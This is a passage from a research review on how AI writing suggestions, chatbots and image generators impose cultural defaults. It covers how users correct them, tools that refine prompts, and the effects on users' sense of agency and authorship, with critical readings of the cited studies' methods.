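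Essays written with suggestions also lost detail. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An essay on biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The descriptions written with suggestions aren't false, but they read more like they were meant for outsiders.

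The evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weaker. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. Of the 36 Indians who had suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of the 24 who did not. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who benefited and who had to edit

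The paper's figures cast doubt on its summary's claim that suggestions gave Americans greater efficiency gains. Average time per task fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by about 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant.

The claim of unequal benefit depends on another measure:

productivity per suggestion = (words written ÷ seconds taken) ÷ suggestions accepted

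Indians scored lower on this measure. They also accepted more of the suggestions they saw than Americans did (25% against 19%), and text from the model made up more of their essays (53% against 42%). But the formula divides a person's whole writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions they accepted. At 0.4 words a second, someone who accepts four suggestions scores 0.10 and someone who accepts six scores 0.07, even if every suggestion was equally useful. The researchers left out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions to limit this problem, but that does not remove it.

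The evidence on editing effort is also weak. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers call this difference large and significant, but their calculation treated 100 random resamples of the same tasks as independent observations. In each group, the percentage varied by more than four points from one resample to the next, so the 4.1-point gap could well be due to chance. People who accept more suggestions also have more opportunities to change one.

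Pizza and Christmas are still probably less useful suggestions for a writer in India than for one in the United States. The study gives better evidence that style changes than of how much effort it takes to resist the change.

### How users correct AI companions

People who talk to a chatbot every day have more ways to correct it. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) studied users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They collected 77 social media complaints about the chatbots' discriminatory statements and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such statements.

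Most of the complaints concerned women or LGBTQ+ people, but some involved nationality. One user mentioned being born in India, and the companion replied that its past interactions with Indians had "not exactly been the best". The researchers identified seven strategies.

| Strategy | What participants said about the results |
|---|---|
| Go back, regenerate the reply or rewrite it | The problem often returned |
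| Give low ratings | One rating might do little, several might help |
| Reason with the companion | Often lasted, but took patience |
| Speak gently and set an example | Could last, but one user found the bias again from a new account |
| Express anger | Sometimes worked, sometimes led to hours of fruitless argument |
| Change the character's settings | Fewer biased statements, though old conversations could still have an influence |
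| Step out of the role-play to object | A quick apology, with little lasting change |

The way chatbots work partly explains this pattern. A language model normally learns nothing permanent during a conversation. For each reply, it processes the earlier messages again, along with any saved settings. Regenerating a reply leaves those messages unchanged, so the same bias is about as likely as before. An argument or a rewritten reply stays in the conversation and can affect later replies, at least until the conversation becomes too long for the model to process in full. This would also explain why the bias returned with a new account.

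Changing the settings makes the most sense when the bias comes from the character's description. Participants noted that a "playboy" or an "emperor" was likely to say offensive things. One participant's companion, based on a historical Chinese man, defended patriarchal values, and the participant wasn't sure whether to teach him about gender equality. Correcting him could make the character less faithful to the period.

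These are users' impressions, and the researchers did not measure how often each strategy worked. They interviewed only people who had used companions for at least six months, which excluded anyone who gave up quickly.

### Correcting in the same conversation or starting again

Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech might add in the second message that the wedding is in Lagos, in the third that the couple are Muslim, and in the fourth that the speech needs British spelling. They could also put all of this into one prompt. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters on tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

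In one experiment, researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and another language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message as a list gave about 95% of the original score, so the splitting itself does not explain the drop.

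For two models, the researchers also tried repeating the requirements. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, each repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
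| One piece per message, then a final message repeating everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second and last rows are the most useful comparison for a user deciding whether to start again. In both, the user's final message contains every requirement, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when that message came at the end of a long conversation. The earlier exchanges seem to have lowered the score even after the user had restated everything.

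Laban and colleagues suggest several reasons. Models often attempt a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on those first attempts. They also tend to neglect what the user said in the middle of the conversation. In the Lagos example, the first draft might describe a white dress and a best man's jokes. Later drafts could change the names and the city but keep the structure of a Western speech, just as an edited picture can keep a stereotyped room.

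This has not been tested in creative writing. The researchers chose tasks with answers they could score, and the loss does not affect every kind of task. Two models translated a document about equally well whether they received it all at once or a few sentences at a time. The models could translate each part without changing the rest, whereas learning that a wedding is Muslim might change the whole speech.

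Conversations also made results less predictable. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's score in its best 10% of attempts with its score in its worst 10%. The best-case score fell by an average of 16% in conversations, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. A user may therefore correct one speech successfully and get a poor result from the same approach the next day.

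The researchers advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have said so far, and then take the summary to a new conversation. Users should check the summary, because it may present the model's assumptions as the user's requirements. Starting again can also lose a good paragraph unless they paste it into the new prompt.

A conversation still helps because people often realize what they forgot to mention only when they see a draft. Image users' prompts grow over a thread for the same reason. Users can learn from a first conversation what the default gets wrong, then write one full prompt.

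### Whether newer models keep track better

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team ran the same kind of test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared old and new models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-4o scored 19.3 points lower out of 100 when it received the instruction in pieces rather than all at once, while Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.7. The scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and the small Qwen3-14B fell more than GPT-4o's. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a user can't assume the most capable model is also the best at following corrections.

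Other tests give mixed results. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was nearly stable and Claude Haiku 4.5 less so. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But follow-up questions may simply be harder, whereas Laban's test keeps the task the same. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the loss also occurs when models answer questions that require several facts, and persists when they can look up documents.

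Li and colleagues also examined whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Overall, scores rose by only 2.7 points. The change helped most when the model had to issue commands to other software, and it made programming results worse.

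Removing old drafts therefore doesn't always help, perhaps because some contain useful work. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Of these conversations, 64% had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. A reply's position in the conversation gave little indication of whether it was harmful, so a user who wants to delete the harmful one would mostly have to guess.

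### Standing instructions and memory

Repeating the same cultural specification in every new conversation is tedious. Many chatbots let users save standing instructions, which the product adds to each new conversation. Some also have a memory, which keeps notes about the user from earlier conversations. Either feature can supply the specification before the first draft, when the chatbot would otherwise use a default.

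The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' study, in which character settings seemed to reduce biased statements but not cancel the influence of old conversations. If chatbot memory works similarly, a user who changes a standing instruction may also need to delete old notes and start a new conversation.

The instruction "I am Finnish" is short, but the results for GPT-4o suggest that it could move the model's values away from those of most Finns. It might also bring stereotypes into requests that have nothing to do with Finland, such as snow in a story about a dentist. An instruction like "use British spelling, prices in euros and no American holidays unless I ask" is narrower, and the user can easily check whether the model has followed it.

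Values are harder to put into a standing instruction. A user could write that adult children in their stories often live with their parents and that nobody regards this as a failure. That is more precise than naming a country, but it would be wrong for a story in which a family member does see it as a failure. A product with memory may also infer a preference from one request. A person in Nairobi who once asked for a story set in Texas might not want American English in the next one, and may not know that the product has saved a note about the earlier request.

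## Tools that refine a prompt for the user

Users who reword prompts themselves have to notice what is wrong and find words that fix it. Researchers have built tools that take over part of this work. Culture-TRIP looks up an unfamiliar object and describes it in the prompt, and Adaptive Prompt Elicitation asks the user questions illustrated with pictures. DiffusionWorldViewer charts who appears in a model's pictures and lets the user change the mix.

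### Looking up an unfamiliar object

A hangari is a Korean earthenware jar for fermenting soybean paste and other foods. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found its name in only 49 captions in a large subset of Stable Diffusion 2's training data, and kimchi in 33,340.

Their tool takes a prompt that contains such a name and searches Wikipedia, then the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model (Llama 3 70B) uses the results to rewrite the prompt and scores the new version from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual detail, and comparison with a well-known object. It then writes feedback on the weak points and rewrites the prompt again. The process stops when the total exceeds 40 out of 50, or after five rounds.

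One version of the hangari prompt described a clay jar for fermented foods. It scored 34, with only 4 points for comparison, and the feedback suggested mentioning a similar vessel from another culture. The next version added a rounded body, a narrow neck and two small handles, and compared the jar to the Japanese donabe and Chinese fermentation vessels. This version scored 44, which was high enough to end the process.

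Describing the body, neck and handles should help, because the image model can probably draw them even if it barely recognizes the name. The comparison is riskier because a donabe is a cooking pot, and the words "Japanese" and "Chinese" may affect the rest of the picture. The tool can't detect this because it scores only the text.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on 25 objects, places and customs from each of eight countries. They recruited 66 people, five to twelve per country, who were natives or had at least three years' experience of the culture. Each participant ranked sets of four pictures, one from the plain prompt and three from different expansions of it. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best, 4 is worst, and random ordering would give 2.5.

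| What people ranked | Plain prompt | Unrefined facts added | Refined for clarity, background and purpose | Refined on all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the culture | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Naturalness of the object | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Inoffensiveness | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.13 |
| Match with the plain prompt | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

The full method ranked first on every question, but it beat the plain prompt in only 61% of direct comparisons. Adding unrefined facts made pictures match the user's request slightly less well than adding nothing.

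The improvement was larger for names that were rare in the training data. It was smallest, and varied widely, for moderately common names such as "mooncake", "lederhosen" and "ao dai" (a Vietnamese garment). The model probably learned these in training, so extra facts help less and may make it follow the rest of the request less closely.

*SAVIER* (Thai, Khong and Le, 2026) tested Culture-TRIP prompts on two other image models, using 50 requests that each named one Vietnamese object, place or custom. A vision-language model checked the pictures against human-verified lists of required features. The expanded prompts raised the average score from 44.8% to 59.1% on FLUX.1 [dev], but only from 52.9% to 55.6% on SDXL.

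Refining the prompts also had side effects. SDXL's pictures matched the original request less well (0.79 out of 1, down from 0.86). FLUX's pictures looked no more Vietnamese overall (2.5 out of 5 both times) but more Chinese (3.1, up from 2.5). These are automatic scores for one picture per prompt, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Asking the user before generating

Culture-TRIP can determine what a hangari looks like, but not whether the user wants it shown in a museum or on a balcony. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks the user about such choices.

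In one example, a member of a hiking club types "an app icon for hiking" into a prompt-refining tool. The tool asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The user clicks one, or chooses "Other" and types an answer. The tool adds each answer to a list of requirements, which the user can edit at any time. When the user submits the list, a language model turns it into a full prompt for the image model.

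To choose a question, a language model imagines many complete versions of what the user might want. The tool then gives each possible question a value:

value of question = importance × H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

p is the share of the imagined versions that contain a given answer, and H measures how uncertain the answer is. If half of the imagined weddings are indoors and half outdoors, H is 1. If 95% have a white dress, H for the dress is 0.29. The tool will then ask about the dress only if it rates that question at least 3.5 times as important as the one about the setting.

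So the tool is least likely to show a question about a default built into its language model. Wen and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that the language model may have cultural biases. The user can still add "red dress" to the list, but has to think of it without a question from the tool.

In the user study, 128 people each worked on one of eight tasks, such as designing a logo or a dream interior. Half used the tool, and half wrote their own prompts. Those with the tool rated the match between their intentions and the results 19.8% higher, with no significant difference in workload. They also needed fewer attempts to get a satisfactory picture (4.9 on average, compared with 8.1). But the 4.9 excludes the pictures that illustrated the roughly 11 questions each participant answered, so the tool may have generated more pictures in total.

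Participants seldom corrected the tool by hand. They added or changed requirements in 13% of their 1,199 actions. They chose "Other" for 4.6% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 people who used the tool never chose it. The options may have been good enough, but Wen and colleagues note that typing an answer also takes more effort than clicking a picture. None of the tasks required a particular culture, so it is unclear whether people would type more if every picture showed the wrong garment.

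### Showing who appears in the pictures

*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that starts from pictures instead of questions. The user types a prompt and Stable Diffusion generates five pictures. A classifier estimates the gender, race and age of the people in them, and the tool shows the results as bar charts.

The user then chooses a new mix. One option is parity, which gives every group the same share, and another matches the population of the United States. A slider moves the original mix part of the way towards parity, and checkboxes let the user pick particular groups. For each picture, the tool draws one gender, one race and one age group at random from the chosen mix. It then steers generation towards these while trying to keep the original composition. The new pictures and charts appear beside the old ones.

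Five pictures give a very rough idea of what a model usually produces. If one in five of its farmers is a woman, there is a 33% chance that none of the five will show a woman. The random draws add more variation, and five pictures of one person each can't include all seven of the classifier's racial groups. Several participants said the parity and US options did not produce the mix they had expected.

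The researchers gave the tool to 18 people with varied backgrounds. They list eleven participants, nine of them from Asia or Africa, whose view of the world did not match the model's pictures. A Kenyan participant asked for a female Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi and found the warriors accurate, but the background was a savanna instead of the skyline the participant had expected. The request for cattle may have contributed, since pictures of herding rarely show tall buildings, but the participant had often seen the same mistake in pictures of Kenya.

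An Egyptian designer asked for a photograph of the Karnak temple in Luxor and felt the result did not reflect Egyptian architecture. The model also did poorly with the pyramids, although it produced good pictures related to the architect Zaha Hadid. The designer blamed the way European colonisers had documented Egyptian heritage.

Both discoveries came from looking at the pictures. The charts could not have revealed them because the tool measures only gender, race and age. It also has no control for changing backgrounds or buildings. Participants asked for controls for background, clothing, body type and wealth. The Egyptian designer needed a model built for a particular style to do good work in that style.

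The existing controls worked better for images of people. The Kenyan participant had given up making birthday posters of friends because the model drew darker skin and facial features badly. For a picture of a Silicon Valley chief executive, this participant selected Black women aged 30 to 49. All five new pictures showed Black people, and three appeared to show women.

Other edits had side effects. A designer from India wanted pictures of varied children doing science experiments, but parity also applied to age and turned one child into an older woman. When the designer selected Black and South East Asian children, only two of the five pictures clearly worked. In another, smoke from a beaker became a head. Participants also noticed that people in edited pictures looked worse and that the classifier often got race wrong.

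### Who decides what is culturally right

The tools differ in how much they leave to the user.

| Question | Culture-TRIP | Adaptive Prompt Elicitation | DiffusionWorldViewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is right? | Web sources and a language model | The user, mostly from options that a language model proposes | The user, within fixed groups for gender, race and age |
| What can the user see? | The rewritten prompt, if the product shows it | Pictures of the options and the list of requirements | Charts, and the pictures before and after |
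| What can the user undo? | The whole rewrite, by returning to the plain prompt | Any requirement on the list | The new mix, by choosing another or keeping the original pictures |
| What can it add to the image model's knowledge? | Facts, in words | The user's and the language model's knowledge, in words | Nothing |

Refining a prompt with web sources can link an object to a different country from the one intended. Jeong and colleagues took "degchi", the name of a cooking pot, from their list for Pakistan. Wikipedia returned an entry about fermented soybeans, and the web search found pages, some apparently from shops, that described the degchi as a utensil in Indian kitchens. The rewritten prompt then called it "a type of traditional Indian cooking pot".

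The sentence isn't false, since people in India do use degchis, but someone in Karachi could get an Indian kitchen without mentioning India and would have to read the rewritten prompt to find out why. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and the web have cultural biases that can affect the results. The people who ranked the pictures could object only after the tool had made its choices.

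DiffusionWorldViewer leaves more to the user, but its designers still chose the presets. The only one based on a real population uses the United States, so someone in Nairobi who wants a local mix has to build it from the checkboxes. Wen and colleagues' tool lets users answer in their own words, which makes it the most flexible of the three for clothes, buildings or rituals, but some participants wanted an easier way to go back or skip a question.

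All three tools help most when the user can recognise a mistake. A Korean user might remove the donabe from the hangari prompt, while someone who has never seen a hangari would probably keep it.

### Objects the image model never learned

None of these tools changes what the image model can draw. As with the racing boat from Kerala, a description from Culture-TRIP helps only if the model can already draw what the words describe.

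Asking questions has the same limit, because the same image model makes the pictures of the options. A user who wants a hangari might have to choose among four generic pots. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) describes this limit in early image agents, which only reasoned about the prompt and rewrote it. The paper proposes getting reference pictures from the live web instead.

Thai and colleagues measured how much photographs can help. Their tool starts with a picture generated from a Culture-TRIP prompt, looks for missing details, adds at most three instructions, and generates a new picture using one or two photographs. They also tested the photographs without the extra instructions. The table shows the scores for required features.

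| Method | SDXL | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.9% | 44.8% |
| Culture-TRIP prompt | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| Culture-TRIP prompt and photographs | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Photographs and extra instructions | 69.6% | 67.3% |

The photographs account for most or all of the improvement over Culture-TRIP, and the extra instructions made no clear difference to this score. But adding only the photographs lowered the score for seven of the 50 requests on SDXL and eight on FLUX. With the full tool, the score for a request involving a phin, a Vietnamese coffee filter, fell from 75% to 25% on FLUX.

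According to *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, the harder part of finding a photograph of something newly introduced is telling it apart from similar things in the search results. A user who knows the object can do this by eye and may need only a way to attach the picture.

### When rewriting helps and when it harms

A rewriter has to understand what the user wants as well as describe it. If we assume that misreading the request always spoils the picture, the chance of success after rewriting is

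chance of reading the request correctly × chance of drawing it once described

With invented numbers, suppose a rewriter reads 80% of requests correctly.

| Request | Success with the plain prompt | Success if the rewriter reads it correctly | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare jar | 5% | 40% | 32% |
| A familiar dress | 70% | 75% | 60% |

The same rewriter makes success with the jar more than six times as likely but makes the dress worse. Rewriting can do little harm when the model barely recognizes a name, but with a familiar object, even a small risk of misreading can outweigh the benefit of the added facts. This would explain why Culture-TRIP helped most with rare names.

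One of its test prompts reads "hanbok are scattered on the floor after a long day". The word "hanbok", a traditional Korean outfit, appears in about 30,000 captions, so the image model has probably learned it. The rewritten prompt keeps the clothes on the floor but adds "Korea's rich cultural heritage", the Three Kingdoms period, and the weddings and festivals where people wear hanbok. These details are relevant to hanbok, but they could make the picture look more like a ceremony when the user wants an untidy bedroom.

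The descriptions that helped with Indian artefacts had a similar problem. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* took them from DALL·E 3's rewriter, which had added details of the objects but also golden lighting, a serene atmosphere and, for a board game, "nostalgia". Someone who wants two teenagers playing the game in a school canteen needs the description of the board but not the nostalgia.

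*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper introducing an image model, reports that many prompt rewriters add redundant or invented details that depart from what the user meant. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found that hidden rewriting added stereotypes, and *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* found that it erased 58% of the gain from a better model.

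A better rewriter can guess more accurately what the user wants, but a short prompt may not contain that information. Wen and colleagues compared automatic rewriting with asking the user questions on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing the user. On one measure of similarity to the intended picture, the original prompts scored 0.47, automatic rewriting 0.51, and asking questions 0.61. A simpler version that asked questions without calculating their value scored 0.60, so most of the gain seems to come from asking at all. The margins of error were wide, and the simulation did not account for real users getting tired of answering questions.

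## Effects on users' sense of agency and creative control

Researchers use "agency" and "control" for four things: getting the result a user wanted, feeling in charge during the process, a person's claim to have made the work, and the freedom to choose what to make. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a user can get exactly the right picture after nine failed prompts and still feel worn down by the system.

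| Kind of agency | Meaning | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the output | Being able to get the intended picture | Record the goal before the first prompt and compare it with the result |
| Feeling of control | The impression of steering the system | Questionnaires, interviews and remarks during the task |
| Authorship | A claim to have made the work | Interviews about credit, ownership and borrowing |
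| Freedom to choose the subject | Being able to attempt a subject without fear of what the system will do with it | Ask what the user would have made without that worry |

Researchers can most easily check control over the output when they know the goal in advance, as in de Groote and Riccio's ten-artist study and the experiments on copying a picture.

Studies often measure users' sense of control indirectly. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), 17 visual artists and hobbyists rated their confusion, confidence, enjoyment and satisfaction after each task. None of these is quite the same as control, and the ratings can mislead. One man rated himself "not confused" after turning a sketch into a picture, although his first few results lacked the cat that was central to the task. He later admitted it had been a little confusing. The researchers suggest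 that some participants wanted to appear confident.

Users' sense of authorship depends on the prompt as well as the picture. The prolific users in *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) treated the two together as the artwork, and wrote templates with gaps for other people to fill. *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts* (Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko, 2024) describes a tension between taking inspiration from someone else's prompt and keeping creative ownership. A user who gets a believable image of a Dhaka street by pasting in a stranger's prompt gains control over the output, but may feel less like its author.

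Freedom to choose the subject is the hardest to study, because prompt logs contain no trace of the pictures people decided not to attempt.

### Work-arounds as an unequal burden

If each attempt has the same chance p of producing an acceptable picture, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one. With invented numbers, a user whose culture matches the default might have p = 0.5 and need two attempts, while one whose culture doesn't might have p = 0.1 and need ten. If both stop after at most ten attempts, the first will almost always succeed and the second about 65% of the time. A researcher who compared only their successful pictures would miss these differences.

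De Groote and Riccio argue that artists do a lot of work, often invisible, when a model stereotypes the people they want to depict. One participant, P04, who wanted a picture of an AI researcher, compared the process to "correcting a kid". The comparison suggests that she felt responsible for the result but had to supervise every step.

It also fits a distinction that de Groote and Riccio take from the philosopher Don Ihde. People may experience a technology as an extension of their own abilities, as with a familiar brush, or as something like another being that they have to deal with. A user can enjoy the second kind of relationship, but de Groote and Riccio conclude that the friction is "not inherently productive". In their sessions, it mostly made extra work and sometimes led to a new stereotype. The study didn't compare groups of users, so it can't show whether the friction burdens some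 groups more than others.

*In-Between Visuals and Visible* (Mim, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews, focus groups and social media to study creative fields in Bangladesh that work with images. It reports that popular generators missed nuances of language, failed to produce local art and architecture, and misrepresented the diversity of the country's people. It also found that the tools limited what marginal artists could explore. Such limits could affect a project from the start, since an architect who can't get local buildings in early sketches may develop a different design.

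Anyone illustrating a proverb might have to explain it to an image generator, but someone working in a language other than English may also have to translate it. In *Generative AI in the Wild* (2024), the founder of a Chinese education start-up describes trying to illustrate a children's book about the proverb of grinding an iron rod into a needle, which comes from a story about the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai. Midjourney couldn't interpret the context, so the team had to explain the whole story in English, which "inevitably lost certain meanings".

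Users also have to look at the failed images. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, collected responses from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 people from different countries and of different genders about Stable Diffusion's harmful depictions. The reaction in the title describes a burden separate from the effort of rewording a prompt, since a user who gets an acceptable tenth picture may already have seen nine that exclude or demean people like them.

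Users in the West can also feel a loss of control. In Dutoit and Caramiaux's study in Western Europe, participants often felt frustrated and powerless when Stable Diffusion ignored parts of their prompts. One said, "I assisted the tool, but I don't know if the tool needed it." Dutoit and Caramiaux contrast this with Stable Diffusion's marketing, which promised to empower billions of people.

The burden of working around the defaults falls on anyone with an unusual request. The argument about inequality is that requests to depict some people's ordinary lives count as unusual. A man in his forties touring national parks with his grandmother is a rare subject almost anywhere, but a house in Dhaka is ordinary to someone who lives there.

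### Giving up a subject

P00, the Pakistani filmmaker whose picture showed a camel's head in a person's hands, wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure. He feared the model would produce a caricature, so he left out the word "prophet" and described a silhouette on a dune. De Groote and Riccio call this self-censorship because he restricted himself before he generated anything. They compare it to how social media users adapt to what they expect a platform's algorithms to do.

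It is unclear whether P00 gave up his subject or only the explicit term for it. One passage in the paper says that he turned to a safer topic, while another says that he avoided the explicit term and described the figure indirectly.

P00 may also have had reasons for caution besides the generator. Many Muslims object to pictures of prophets, so he might have asked a human illustrator for a silhouette with a hidden face too. The questionnaire had also just asked him to predict how the model would stereotype or censor his subject. His precaution didn't fully protect him, since the camel's head was still misplaced in the image.

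Other users give up after seeing what the model does. Some of Dutoit and Caramiaux's participants switched to conventional phrasing, such as asking for a family portrait. Others dropped their idea and worked on whatever the system had produced first. One participant abandoned the grandmother and grandson to find out what unconventional pictures the system could make.

The loss of creative control can outlast a single session. The Kenyan participant who tested DiffusionWorldViewer had already stopped making birthday posters of friends because the model drew darker skin badly. When users like this give up, the average number of attempts per picture can fall even though the system has not improved, so usage data could make the burden look smaller when it has become too much for some users.

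### Resistance and appropriation

Some artists want resistance from a model. *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, 2024) reports on a workshop with 15 artists from 10 countries who use image generators in their work. The artists described the models as an artistic medium or an everyday tool, and thought true creativity meant going beyond what a model readily produces. If they are right, a default gives an artist something to work against. They also thought companies harmed the models by removing glitches and limiting what the models could do. The users in *The Prompt Artists* similarly looked for glitches they could turn into styles.

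Different users want opposite things from a generator, which is a problem for anyone designing one. Removing the glitch that put a camel's head in a person's hands would have helped P00, but some artists might want to keep that sort of accident.

*AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (Qadri, Mirowski and Denton, 2025) makes a more ambitious case for appropriation, in which users turn a tool to their own purposes. It reports on a project on Persian Gulf art that involved eight weeks of experiments and discussions among artists, art historians and curators. The sociologist Howard Becker used "art world" for the network of critics, curators, suppliers and audiences around an artist. The paper concludes that art worlds can adapt AI to local needs, develop "hacks" for things that matter in their culture, and imagine other directions for the technology.

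A companion paper by Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024), *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, describes some of this work. Three artists and three expert commentators met in a workshop. The artists then experimented for several weeks with any models and data they liked, and could consult the commentators regularly. Afterward, everyone met again to discuss the results.

One artist wanted to create a female Iranian character but found the existing sources too limited. The artist made three custom models: one from Instagram photographs of contemporary women, one from old photographs in an archive about women in Iran under the Qajar dynasty, which ended in 1925, and one from traditional Iranian paintings. The artist then used the three models in a repeated loop to produce a character that drew on all of them. The sources could also fill gaps in one another. The artist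 and a museum curator had discussed whom social media leaves out, and the archive offered a historical view from women themselves.

Another artist tried to put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into pictures of carpets and ceramics. The artist liked that the lettering looked woven into the carpet, but the text was gibberish. The curator compared it with nineteenth-century orientalist paintings, in which European artists imitated the writing on carpets with squiggles. The artist then suggested using the false writing to comment on that history.

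People who see work-arounds as a burden could reply that this changes the work. The artist remains its author and may have a clearer idea than before, but still doesn't have a carpet with a readable slogan. The project also depended on resources that few users have. The participating artists had shown work at places such as the Venice Biennale and the Centre Pompidou, and had weeks to experiment and scholars to consult. Making three custom models is much more work than rewriting a prompt.

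Defenders of appropriation could answer that searching an archive for photographs can teach an artist something about the subject, whereas repeatedly typing "fully clothed" probably can't. De Groote and Riccio also report a few welcome surprises, though they describe them as rare. P07 was surprised to get a woman as the default café owner, and P08 hadn't expected to be able to depict gay men kissing.

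The models' resistance may also have contributed little to the creativity in the Persian Gulf project. The idea for the carpets came from the first workshop, before the experiments began, after one commentator described how outsiders have seen Persian culture through historical objects and another described everyday resistance in Iran. Only the idea of using the false writing came from a failure of the model. The project is better evidence for the value of informed critics than for the value of a tool that gets a culture wrong.

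Critics of the burden on users compare users with one another and ask why some must work harder for the same result, while defenders of appropriation often compare using a flawed generator with having none. *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-) Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) describes generative models as offering new ways to make images for people who struggle to see their cultures accurately represented, and as requiring less skill to begin. Someone who can't draw or pay an illustrator may gain control from a biased generator and still have less control than a user whose culture matches the default.

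Users find a tool's resistance easiest to welcome when they can choose whether to deal with it. An artist may build an exhibition around unreadable Persian, but a teacher making a worksheet for tomorrow needs the text to be correct.

### How users explain failures

A user who can't tell why a picture failed has to guess whether the system or the prompt is at fault before deciding what to do next. In *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues interviewed 19 users and identified two barriers: getting the system to follow the user's intentions and learning how to write prompts. Dutoit and Caramiaux report that, in the same interviews, users with a clear vision were often frustrated when important parts of it failed to appear, which the researchers connected with a loss of autonomy. Someone trying to recreate a family wedding would probably be in this group.

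People also develop folk theories, which are informal explanations of a system they can't inspect. Before their tasks, ten of Liu and colleagues' 17 participants agreed that they understood the inner workings of image generators. But five participants thought that the AI searched for images online and combined them, and another five thought that it retrieved results from an existing dataset. (The paper doesn't say whether these were the same ten people.)

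When a picture went wrong, several participants blamed the prompt, and so indirectly themselves. One said that it was "all about the prompt" and that the AI had tried its best.

These beliefs could be especially misleading when users request cultural content. Photographs of Rohingya clothing exist online, so a user who thinks the generator searches the web may conclude that the right keywords will find them. The user may then keep rewording the prompt after each failure, even if the model never learned to draw the clothes. People may blame themselves more for these failures than for others, even though they are less at fault. This is a guess, since the study's tasks involved subjects such as a dog in a living room and did not test cultural knowledge.

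Liu and colleagues also made a short comic-style tutorial and had participants complete some tasks with it and others by experimenting on their own. The tutorial explained that image models learn patterns from many labelled pictures, and that a model may emphasise some words in a prompt and miss others. For the tasks that started from text, 16 of the 17 participants said the tutorial helped them understand how the AI worked. Across all the tasks, average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 with the tutorial and 3.4 without it, while average confusion was 2.3 with it and 2.7 without. The researchers use these ratings as context for the interviews and do not claim they prove the tutorial works.

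Better explanations of how the AI works may still leave the blame with the user. One participant believed that the AI searched the web for pictures of dogs. After the tutorial, he worried about overloading it with information and wanted advice on how detailed his prompt should be. His understanding was more accurate, but he still saw a better prompt as the remedy. For cultural requests, a tutorial would also need to explain that the model can't draw some objects, however well the user describes them.

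Understanding the system can also conflict with users' sense of creative freedom. Four participants held back from the tutorial because they feared it would limit their creativity, and one said she preferred to follow her intuition in creative work. A guide to cultural prompting might therefore improve some users' pictures but make those users feel less in control. Liu and colleagues recommend optional help that people can call up when a result surprises them.

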